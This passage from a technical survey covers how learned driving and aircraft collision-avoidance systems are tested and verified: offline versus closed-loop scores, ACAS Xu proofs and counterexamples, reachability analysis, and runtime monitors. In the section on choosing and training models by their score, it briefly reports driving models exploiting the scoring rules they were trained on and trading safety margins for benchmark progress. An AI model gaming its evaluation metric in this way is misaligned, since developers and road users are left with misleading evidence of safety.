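2. Keep the combinations where the car is safe with the perfect classifier but crashes with the useless one. Only there can a classifier's errors decide the outcome.
3. Generate pictures for these combinations and find some that the real classifier gets wrong.
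4. Simulate the car again with those errors and check whether it crashes.

A test set would count each missed car as one error, whether or not it led to a crash. The simulated car had radar with a range of 30 m and relied on the classifier only beyond that distance. At 25 mph and a starting distance of 40 m, missing a car led to a crash. At the same speed and a starting distance of 45 m, a similar error was harmless, and the simulated car stayed more than 7 m from the obstacle. A different classifier missed a car less than 5 m away, which made no difference because the radar covered that range.

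In a second system, a network that detected cows on the road reached 95% accuracy on its validation images. Dreossi and colleagues then searched for images the network got wrong and ran some of them in the simulator, where most led to a collision. This method can show that a dangerous error exists, but it does not estimate how often such errors occur on the road.

*MoDitector* (2025) extends this kind of search to driving systems with several modules. It looks for collisions that coincide with errors in one chosen module and weights each detection error by (D − d)/D, where d is the object's distance and D is the sensor range. With a range of 50 m, an error at 10 m has a weight of 0.8 and one at 40 m has a weight of 0.2.

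The timing of a missed detection matters as well as distance. In the mathematical model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a missed hazard leads to a serious accident if the car should have been braking hard, and to a minor one if gentle braking would have been enough.

Another approach replaces the detector in a simulation with a random model of its errors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes earlier work arguing that such simulations may not need photorealistic images if they reproduce the distribution of errors well enough. For the two detectors above, that distribution would have to include burst lengths as well as the 1% miss rate.

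### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed judging a detector by how much its errors change a car's plan. They trained a network to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given a map and the objects around it. The tester runs this planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The score, called PKL, compares the two predictions:

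PKL = Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) × log(pₜ(x)/qₜ(x))

Here pₜ(x) is the probability that the car is at position x at time t given the true objects, and qₜ(x) is the same probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0.

As a simplified example, suppose the planner gives a 90% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of stopping. If the detector falsely reports a car directly ahead, these chances might change to 20% and 80%. The score is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. If the false detection is instead 30 m behind and the plan stays the same, the score is 0.

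Philion and colleagues selected 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. The nuScenes score combines the usual measure of detection accuracy, average precision, with errors in position, size, heading and speed. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the set that PKL rated as more dangerous. Some comments suggested that the people who wrote them had misunderstood the task, and opinions are weaker evidence than driving results. PKL also assumes that other road users do not react during the seconds it covers.

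In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) compared detection scores with driving results. They trained eight types of laser-based detector, saved each halfway through training and at the end, and connected all 16 versions to the same planner in CARLA. Each version drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km.

| Offline score | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with number of collisions |
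|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Distance between the ends of the two plans | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The planner-based scores predicted collisions less well than ordinary average precision did. But these scores measured the distance between two plans in metres, so the study did not test PKL itself. With only 16 detectors, the small differences in the Driving Score column mean little. Giving nearby objects more weight raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the Driving Score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of their routes.

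These correlations are higher than most of those for steering networks in the previous section. There are two likely reasons: a half-trained detector is easy to tell from a finished one, and Schreier and colleagues calculated the offline scores from logs of the same closed-loop drives. Like the pre-failure images in the model-car replication, these logs exist only after an online test. The study therefore shows that detection errors during a drive are closely related to the drive's outcome, but not that a score on older recordings predicts it.

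The system also filtered out some errors. An object reached the planner only after the tracker had followed it for four frames in a row, so a false detection in a single frame had no effect. At 20 frames per second, the same filter delays the response to a real object by at least 0.15 seconds.

Planner-based scores have the further drawback that they depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore recommends comparing detectors only when the scores come from the same one. Several newer scores measure consequences in other ways:

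- *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects and those with little influence on the plan. It measures errors at an object's corners instead of its centre, because a car has to clear the corners.
- *EPSM* (2025) combines the risks from object and lane detection errors, and finds dangerous errors that conventional scores miss.
- *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much effort, such as braking, a car would need to avoid a collision after each error.
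- *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies simple geometric conditions to the detected boxes, and checks the resulting score against collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

### Delays and interactions between components

In an offline test, a network can take as long as it needs to process each frame, but in a moving car the scene changes while the network computes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports that Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, takes 99 milliseconds from input to output. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in that time. The survey criticizes many papers for not reporting such delays, although researchers can measure them without a vehicle.

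Some failures appear only when components run together. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the detections. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds (eight frames at 20 frames per second) led to collisions in 27.3% of highway-following runs. Testing the detector alone would have shown a few missed frames, and testing the controller with correct detections would have shown no fault.

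Testers can look for such problems by deliberately adding faults. The framework in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers late recognition, missed objects and detected positions that slowly drift from the true ones.

### Safe plans that differ from the recording

Scores based on similarity to a human driver penalise safe alternatives, which may explain IDM's low open-loop score in nuPlan. They can even favour a dangerous plan. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road, and the human passes 1.5 m to the left of its centre. A plan that passes 1.5 m to the right is equally safe but is 3 m from the human's path. A plan that drives straight into the obstacle is only 1.5 m from that path, so it gets the better score.

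The penalty is largest where drivers have several reasonable options. On an empty single-lane road there are few alternatives, so similarity to the human driver is a more reasonable measure. A tester can reduce the problem by scoring safety and progress directly, as NAVSIM does, or by asking people to rate plans.

### Changed images and mismatched objectives

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cited in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attributes the difference between offline and closed-loop results to observational domain shift and objective mismatch. Observational domain shift here means that the images look different, for example because a simulator renders them, not that the car has reached an unfamiliar position.

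The team recreated 421 navhard scenes in the MetaDrive simulator. Each model replanned every half second during eight-second runs, while other road users repeated their recorded motion. The Driving Score was the share of the route completed multiplied by the average NAVSIM-type score during the run. Replays of the human drives scored 91.1. The best unmodified model, openpilot, scored 64.8, and the others scored between 26 and 52.

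To measure the effect of the images, the team changed how the scenes looked while keeping the car's positions fixed. The models' plans moved much further from the human path. A network that adjusted the models' internal features to resemble those from real images recovered much of the loss. Some closed-loop failures may therefore come from the simulator's graphics. If so, the offline score is less optimistic than the full difference between offline and closed-loop scores suggests.

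To study the objectives, the team had models propose several plans, then chose among them using either the model's own ranking or the simulator's score. The difference in driving between the two methods grew once runs lasted longer than the four seconds the models plan ahead. The correlation between offline and closed-loop scores also fell sharply in longer runs.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that mismatched objectives are the main cause. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same mismatch, in which training minimises differences from an expert while driving requires good results over a long period. But Zhao and colleagues count compounding error as part of objective mismatch, so their result does not show that anything other than compounding error is responsible.

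They also built a correction that adjusts the images' features, ranks the proposed plans again and keeps the old plan unless a new one is better. It raised the model RAP's score from 52.1 to 80.9 and DiffusionDrive's from 43.3 to 67.8. These gains are hard to interpret because the correction assumes an accurate map and good estimates of other vehicles' motion, and it ranks plans by much the same criteria as the simulator's final score.

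### Road users who do not react

In a recording, other road users respond to the human driver, not to the model. If a driver in the next lane slowed down to let the human merge, the gap opens whatever the model plans, so a plan that merges too abruptly can still look safe. The test can also be too harsh. If the model brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind keeps going and hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

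The BridgeSim results suggest that recorded traffic can be the harsher test when the loop is closed:

| Driving Score | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic | Hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 52.1 | 60.0 | 51.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 | 45.3 | 38.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 28.2 |

If the runs were otherwise the same, all three models scored 2 to 8 points higher when other vehicles reacted to them. They scored lower when the other vehicles drove in ways designed to cause near-collisions. A model that drifts or hesitates soon departs from the human driver's path and timing, and recorded traffic doesn't adjust, so collisions become more likely. A single four-second plan has less time to depart from them, so it probably benefits more from gaps that other drivers made for the human.

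Simulated drivers can also bias test results. In nuPlan, the reactive vehicles follow rules similar to those of IDM, one of the planners under test. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, warns that this may give IDM an unfair advantage.

### Choosing and training models by their score

When developers test many models on the same recordings and keep the one with the highest score, that score is partly luck. Suppose 20 models each have a true pass rate of 90%, and a developer tests them on 400 clips. The standard error of each result is √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92.8% on average, although it is no better than the rest. The effect is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same clips. Testing the chosen model on a fresh test set removes the effect, as long as the developer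 does not also use that set for selection.

Testing on new recordings does not help if a model has learned to exploit the scoring rule. Developers train many current models on the same kind of score they later use to judge them. According to *LaWanle*, Hydra-MDP and DrivoR learn from rule-based plan scores, and AutoVLA receives such scores as rewards.

DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to DiffusionDrive. It scores higher than the original on NAVSIM but lower in BridgeSim (29.8 against 43.3), where it completed 46% of the route on average, compared with 61%. This comparison does not prove that the rewards caused the decline, because DiffusionDriveV2 may also be more sensitive to the simulator's images. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites other studies in which training on offline rewards reduced safety margins in favour of progress, or in which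 gains reversed when the car's method of carrying out its plans changed.

Closed-loop benchmarks can have the same problem. *LaWanle* leaves out CARLA benchmarks partly because their few scripted scenes let a model adapt to the simulator.

### When offline results should look too good

The development process tends to make offline results too optimistic. If a system drives well despite a poor score, the developer can easily spot the false alarm and loosen the pass mark or change the measure. A false pass stays hidden until someone runs the system in a situation where it fails. Developers also tend to keep the models with the best offline scores, which are the ones most likely to have benefited from luck or a weakness in the scoring rule.

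Offline results should therefore be too optimistic for a component that developers selected or trained using its offline score, especially if its errors come in bursts or affect what it sees next. They can be too pessimistic for a system that nobody tuned to that score, such as IDM, which did far better in nuPlan's closed-loop test than in its open-loop one. They can also be too pessimistic for a detector with scattered misses if a tracker fills the gaps.

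## Does a proof about the network hold for the whole system?

A proof about a network alone shows that the output stays in a stated range for every input in a stated region. But it covers only a single run of the network, while the safety of the whole system depends on the combined effect of many consecutive runs.

### One proof, two plants

Suppose a tool has proved that for every state x between −3 and 3, a controller's output u lies within 0.05 of −0.5x. Engineers call the physical system that a controller acts on the plant. Here are two plants, where x′ is the state one step later:

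- Plant A: x′ = 1.2x + u
- Plant B: x′ = 1.6x + u

Let w be the controller's error, which is at most 0.05 in size. Substituting u = −0.5x + w gives x′ = 0.7x + w for plant A and x′ = 1.1x + w for plant B. In plant A, each step shrinks the old state by 30% before adding the new error. Starting from zero, the state therefore never exceeds 0.05/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.17. In plant B, each step enlarges the old state by 10%, and the bound after n steps is

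0.05 × (1.1ⁿ − 1)/0.1

The bound reaches about 2.9 after 20 steps, and a constant error of 0.05 in one direction would take the state that far. At step 21 the bound is 3.2, which is outside the region the proof covers, so from then on the proof no longer limits the controller's output.

The proof about the controller is the same in both cases. If safety requires x to stay below 1, the proof is enough for plant A but not for plant B, where the bound on x passes 1 at step 12.

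### What the first ACAS Xu proofs covered

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the distance between its own aircraft and an intruder, and the direction and speed of each, to issue one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of over 2 GB. In an early prototype, developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. The system switches between the networks according to its previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

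*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that proves properties of such networks. Each network has 300 units that output their input or zero, whichever is larger. Once each unit is assigned one of these two cases, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can check whether any input that fits those cases violates the property. But there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. The program avoids checking most of them by temporarily allowing incorrect unit outputs, correcting them one at a time, and splitting a unit into its two cases only when the corrections keep failing.

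The team checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on one:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
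| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for 1 network |
| Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right" | Strong left turn | Proved for 1 network |
| Intruder far away (two versions) | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network each |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer for 1 network |
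| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for 1 network |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The violation in the last row confirmed a fault that had already appeared in simulations. The program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.

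The property for an approaching intruder shows how little these proofs establish about collisions. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft flying at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They close at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in under a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways, but a near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, they will therefore come too close even if the network satisfies the property.

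Whether the aircraft ever get into this position depends on the advisories of the preceding minute and on how the aircraft turned in response. None of the ten properties describes either. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up that question under assumptions that favoured the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Their method works backwards from collisions:

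1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the altitude difference is changing.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the positions where the networks would have issued the advisory in question. To make this a finite check, round the state to a grid and run the network once for each grid point.
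4. Go back another second and repeat. If no positions remain, that collision cannot happen in the rounded system. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, there is a path from a normal start to a collision.
5. Replay the path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, use a finer grid and search again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a path that also led to a collision under the original networks. In one case, an intruder at 1,100 feet per second approached from behind an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second. The slower aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the system turned it back, and the two came within 254 feet of each other. They would not have collided without the system. In another case, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but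 the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way.

A third collision, with a much slower intruder, took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder's direction passed the point where the angle jumps from −180° to 180°, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input probably caused the collision.

They also proved that the rounded system is safe if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the search found another collision. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, but it is limited. It applies to networks with rounded inputs, not to the original ones, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, in which time two fast aircraft can close by 2,400 feet.

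These failures would be hard to find by sampling. In Bak and Tran's simulations of random encounters, about 1 in 88,000 ended in a near collision when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and about 1 in 21 million when their altitude difference was changing. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, every near collision involved an intruder flying at 928 feet per second or faster, whereas the search had found a case at 390. Neither the search nor the uniform sampling estimates how often such encounters occur in real traffic. Bak and Tran also criticize the usual risk measure, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can greatly reduce that number and still cause some collisions itself.

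### How reachability works, and why it is pessimistic

Most closed-loop proofs work forwards from the start instead:

1. Choose a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's outputs for all states in the set.
3. Apply the plant's equations to get a set that contains every possible next state, and another that contains every state passed on the way.
4. Check that neither set contains an unsafe state.
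5. Repeat from step 2 with the set of next states.

The proof covers as many steps as the tool completes. It covers unlimited time when the new set of states lies entirely inside the old one. In plant A, for example, every state between −0.2 and 0.2 leads to a state between −0.19 and 0.19, so the state can never leave the original range.

Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools use larger, simpler ones, such as boxes. This over-approximation keeps a successful proof valid but can make a safe system look unsafe. Suppose a tool handles plant A by bounding x and u separately. If x is between −r and r, then u is between −(0.5r + 0.05) and 0.5r + 0.05. The tool then combines every x with every u, including cases where the controller pushes the state further from zero, which it does not do for any sizeable x. The calculated limit is now 1.7r + 0.05, although the true one is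 0.7r + 0.05:

| Step | True limit on the state | Limit calculated with separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 2.36 |

A tool can reduce this effect by tracking how the output depends on the state or splitting the sets into smaller pieces, but both take more computing time.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measured the effect on a small rover driving around an obstacle. It compared a new method, which solves an equation on a fine grid of states, with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that passes sets from step to step. Both methods calculated the starting states from which the rover might hit the obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the new method's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for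 2.5 seconds.

A failed closed-loop proof is therefore weak evidence of danger unless the tool also produces a concrete collision, as Bak and Tran's did. Most errors in offline tests of driving networks were false passes. Reachability analysis is also done before deployment, but judged against its own model of the system, its only possible errors are false alarms.

### Systems that use a camera

The methods above need a formula for each part of the loop, but no formula gives the image a camera will record in a given state. Researchers have tried replacing the camera with a network that generates images, or replacing both the camera and the perception network with a bound on the perception error.

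#### Generated images of a runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced the standard example, often called TaxiNet. An aircraft with a camera on its wing taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from each image, and a simple formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft leaves the runway if it strays more than 10 m from the centreline.

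The team trained an image generator on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent all other variation between images. Connecting the generator to the perception network gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and existing tools can calculate bounds for it. The team divided the starting positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells and applied closed-loop verification to the combined system.

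To obtain its proof, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) had to reduce colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 × 16 and replace the original image generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The proof covers only images that this smaller network can generate. If the network never generates a shadow across the runway centreline, for example, the proof does not cover runways with such a shadow.

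#### Bounds on the perception error

Lin and colleagues analysed the same taxiing task without modelling images. They measured the perception network's errors on a test set of simulated runway images, chose limits that covered a given share of those errors, and calculated the worst effect that errors within those limits could have over 20 seconds. Their controller keeps the aircraft on the runway when the limits cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the controller is no longer safe in the worst case, but adjusting two settings in the steering formula makes it safe again.

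The 99.68% figure applies to single images, so it is not the share of runs that are safe. If each run used 400 images with independent errors, about 72% of runs would contain at least one error outside the limits. One such error might not push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer apply to that run. The limits also come from images chosen in advance, so they may be too low for the states the aircraft's own steering leads to.

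Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, used complete closed-loop runs instead. Their method also takes into account that perception errors are larger in some states than in others:

1. Run the system many times and record the state and the perception error at every step.
2. Divide the states into regions.
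3. For each region, find the largest error in each run and sort these values.
4. With N runs, use the value at position (N + 1)(1 − αᵢ), rounded up, as the bound for region i. A new run then exceeds this bound with a probability of at most αᵢ.
5. Choose the αᵢ so that they add up to 5%. The chance that a new run exceeds any of the bounds is then at most 5%.
6. Carry out a worst-case reachability analysis with these bounds.

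For example, with 1,500 runs and three regions sharing the 5% equally, the bound in each region is the 1,476th smallest value, and 24 runs exceed it. This guarantees that the system stays within the calculated sets for the entire run with at least 95% probability.

In the test system, Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to gain momentum on one hill to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from deliberately blurred images. With seven regions, the widths of the calculated sets over 90 steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method that sets a separate bound for each time step. On 2,000 new runs, the perception errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of cases. The tighter result took 256 hours to verify instead of 48. With three regions, the result was looser than the earlier method's best.

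The guarantee assumes that the plant's equations are exactly right and that future runs resemble the recorded ones. A new version of the controller leads the system to different states, so the developer has to collect new runs, which makes the proof depend on an online test.

#### Images with physical settings

The two extra numbers in the TaxiNet generator have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a proof over their range covers. Akinwande and colleagues replaced them with physical quantities such as lighting. They call the resulting generator a stochastic world model. It can be trained in under a minute and uses only operations that verification tools can bound.

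The test case for the verification method is a simulated car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Starting distances of 0 to 60 m and speeds of 0 to 30 m/s form a grid of 10,000 cells. The method simulates runs from each cell to look for collisions, then tries to prove that the cells where it found none are safe, working forwards, backwards or both.

| Image generator | Method | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved |
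|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, grey images | Earlier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Earlier generator, grey images | New | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | New | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Almost all of the 3,868 cells that the earlier method had left unresolved turned out to be safe, which shows how pessimistic an "unresolved" verdict can be. For the last row, the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells and had replaced the benchmark's perception network with a type that is easier to verify.

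The method found a collision in 35% of cells, but these collisions are weak evidence about the network because most were unavoidable. At full braking, the simulated car slows by 7.9 m/s every second, so no controller could stop it in time from about 32% of the starting region.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) use a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that if a generator also uses numbers without physical meaning, the verifier has to consider many images that the camera would never record. On four test systems, their bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those for a generator with such numbers, but the proof covers fewer images. Akinwande and colleagues object that one image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather, which are a large part of what makes camera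 systems hard to verify.

World models can also make a proof too pessimistic. The proof for the braking car allows the lighting to change at every step, 20 times a second, although the training runs kept it constant. The proof could still be too optimistic about the real car, because there is no formal guarantee that the generated images match a real camera's. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the colour world model scored 0.82 against images from the driving simulator, compared with 0.49 for an earlier generator.

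### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, the action that caused the problem may lie many steps before the unsafe state. A car may already be too fast to stop by the time it sees an obstacle. Retraining can correct this but may introduce new faults elsewhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed proof to find out which actions to change. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the states into cells and take one fixed action in each:

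1. Run the reachability analysis forwards until a set of states leads to an unsafe one.
2. Search for other actions that would keep the system safe from there.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search again, now requiring safety for one step more.
4. Combine the changes needed for all failures so that each cell still has a single action.
5. Change only those cells, and repeat the analysis from the earliest step affected.

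ReachECO either returns a controller with a proof of safety or reports that it found no repair. On a cruise control task, it repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds each and proved them safe for unlimited time. When it was also given the states from which a collision was unavoidable, the repair took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the controller. A retraining method with the same information also led to proofs of safety, but it changed 97% of the controller. For a docking spacecraft, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour, less than 0.001% of its cells.

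The original controller for a simulated car completed 1,000 random runs safely, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to obtain a proof. Kresse and colleagues do not know whether the original controller was dangerous. The runs hardly ever visited several of the repaired regions, so the analysis may have found either rare failures or false alarms. A thousand safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

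### What the proofs assume

Each closed-loop proof holds for a mathematical model of the plant, the sensors and the environment:

| System | Plant | Sensors | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Constant speed, exact and immediate turns | No errors | Intruder flies straight at constant speed |
| Taxiing with error limits | Exact equations, constant speed | Errors never exceed the limits | Runway images like those in the test set |
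| Mountain Car | Exact equations | Errors distributed as in the recorded runs | Same starting positions and image blur |
| Braking car | Fixed braking strength | Every image is one the generator can produce | Stationary obstacle, conditions within set ranges |
| Cruise control | Known equations | Exact distance and speed | Car in front keeps a constant speed |

A proof can allow for more variation, such as a range of braking strengths, but the calculated sets then grow and the proof becomes harder to complete, so developers have a reason to keep the assumptions narrow. Any variation they leave out can make the result overstate the safety of the real system, even if the calculation is conservative for the model. For example, the repaired cruise controllers are provably safe for unlimited time as long as the car in front keeps its speed, but the proof does not cover the case where that car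 brakes.

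## What does checking during operation add?

A runtime monitor only has to check the present situation, whereas a test or proof completed before deployment has to allow for every situation the system might meet. The monitor can use the measured state, the component's latest inputs and its proposed output. It needs to look only a few seconds ahead because the check will soon run again. The Technical University of Munich's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification*, a project with Ford, checks a car's plans while it drives because nobody knows before deployment what its surroundings will be.

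Plant B from the previous section, where x′ = 1.6x + u, shows how much this can help. A proof about its controller was not enough to keep x between −1 and 1, because small errors could grow from step to step. A monitor that measures x at every step can calculate 1.6x + u before the command takes effect, so old uncertainty does not build up. Suppose a fallback controller can push the state by up to 0.5 in either direction. The monitor then needs only one rule:

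apply u if |1.6x + u| ≤ 0.83; otherwise use the fallback

At full strength, the fallback can hold the state at 0.83, since 1.6 × 0.83 − 0.5 ≈ 0.83. A state that starts within this range never leaves it, whatever the network outputs. A limit of 1 would trigger the fallback too late. At x = 0.9 nothing has gone wrong yet, but even with the fallback at full strength, the state grows to 0.94 after one step and 1.004 after two.

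### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting example. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

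Nobody can check a steering command for correctness in this way. Simplex therefore checks whether the system could still recover after the command, and lets a doubtful command through if it could. According to Sha, the complex component must be unable to corrupt the simple one, and the simple one must always run on time and work despite the faults that the designers considered. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

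*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to neural networks that controlled a rotating pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, the researchers calculated a set of states from which the backup controller is certain to recover. The rover's possible dangers were too varied for this calculation, so its monitor enforces limits on speed and on distance from obstacles. These limits are sensible, but they do not guarantee that the backup controller can recover.

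### Reachability on board

On a public road, the recoverable states depend on the traffic, so the car has to calculate them as it drives. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, do this with reachability analysis:

1. Take the intended path from any planner, learned or not.
2. Calculate every position that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds.
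3. Find the last moment on the intended path at which the car could still brake or swerve to safety, whatever the others legally do.
4. From that moment, plan a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a state the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, follow the intended path for now. If not, keep to the plan that passed in the previous cycle, including its fail-safe ending.

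The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. After that, each cycle either approves a new plan or keeps the old one, so the car always has an approved plan to follow.

One condition for a safe ending is enough distance to the vehicle ahead. If the car drives at v and can brake at a, the vehicle ahead drives at w and can brake at b (at least as hard as the car), and the brakes take δ seconds to respond, the car needs a gap of

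v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vδ

In the test drives, a was 4 m/s², b was 5 m/s² and δ was 0.3 s. With both vehicles at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the formula gives 9 m. It gives 28 m if the vehicle ahead is stationary.

The guarantee is that the car never causes a collision. It assumes that other road users obey traffic rules, the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, and the braking and steering limits are right. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) likewise limits its guarantee to the modelled uncertainties and behaviours.

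The calculation must also finish in time, and heavier traffic requires more computation. Gruber and Althoff's method in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore starts with a coarse, cautious assessment and refines it if time allows. *SanDRA* (2025) applies onboard reachability analysis with fail-safe plans to a language model that chooses driving manoeuvres.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW, some of them with a planner designed to choose random speeds and swerve from side to side. The car stayed safe in all 127. The traffic was simple, with foam dummies and simulated vehicles as obstacles.

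To find out how often the method would interfere in dense traffic, they applied it afterwards to recordings of a human driving between two BMW sites near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, it rejected 101 of 6,157 plans (1.6%). The team judged about half of the rejections justified:

| Cause | Justified | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | Yes | 26 |
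| Very uncertain data about the surroundings | Yes | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | Yes | 3 |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | No | 33 |
| Numerical failure in the planning software | No | 14 |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | No | 7 |

Several rejections in a row can belong to one intervention. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds, or about eight checks, so the 54 unjustified rejections amount to at least seven interventions. If the drive took the average 23 minutes, that is at least 18 an hour. Even the longest would have slowed the car by only 30%. The study measured false alarms but not the share of hazards that the method catches.

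### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Onboard reachability needs to know where obstacles are and how vehicles move. A monitor for a camera network often has only the images and the network's internal values, known as features. It can measure how far the current features z lie from those of the training data, which have mean μ and covariance Σ. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

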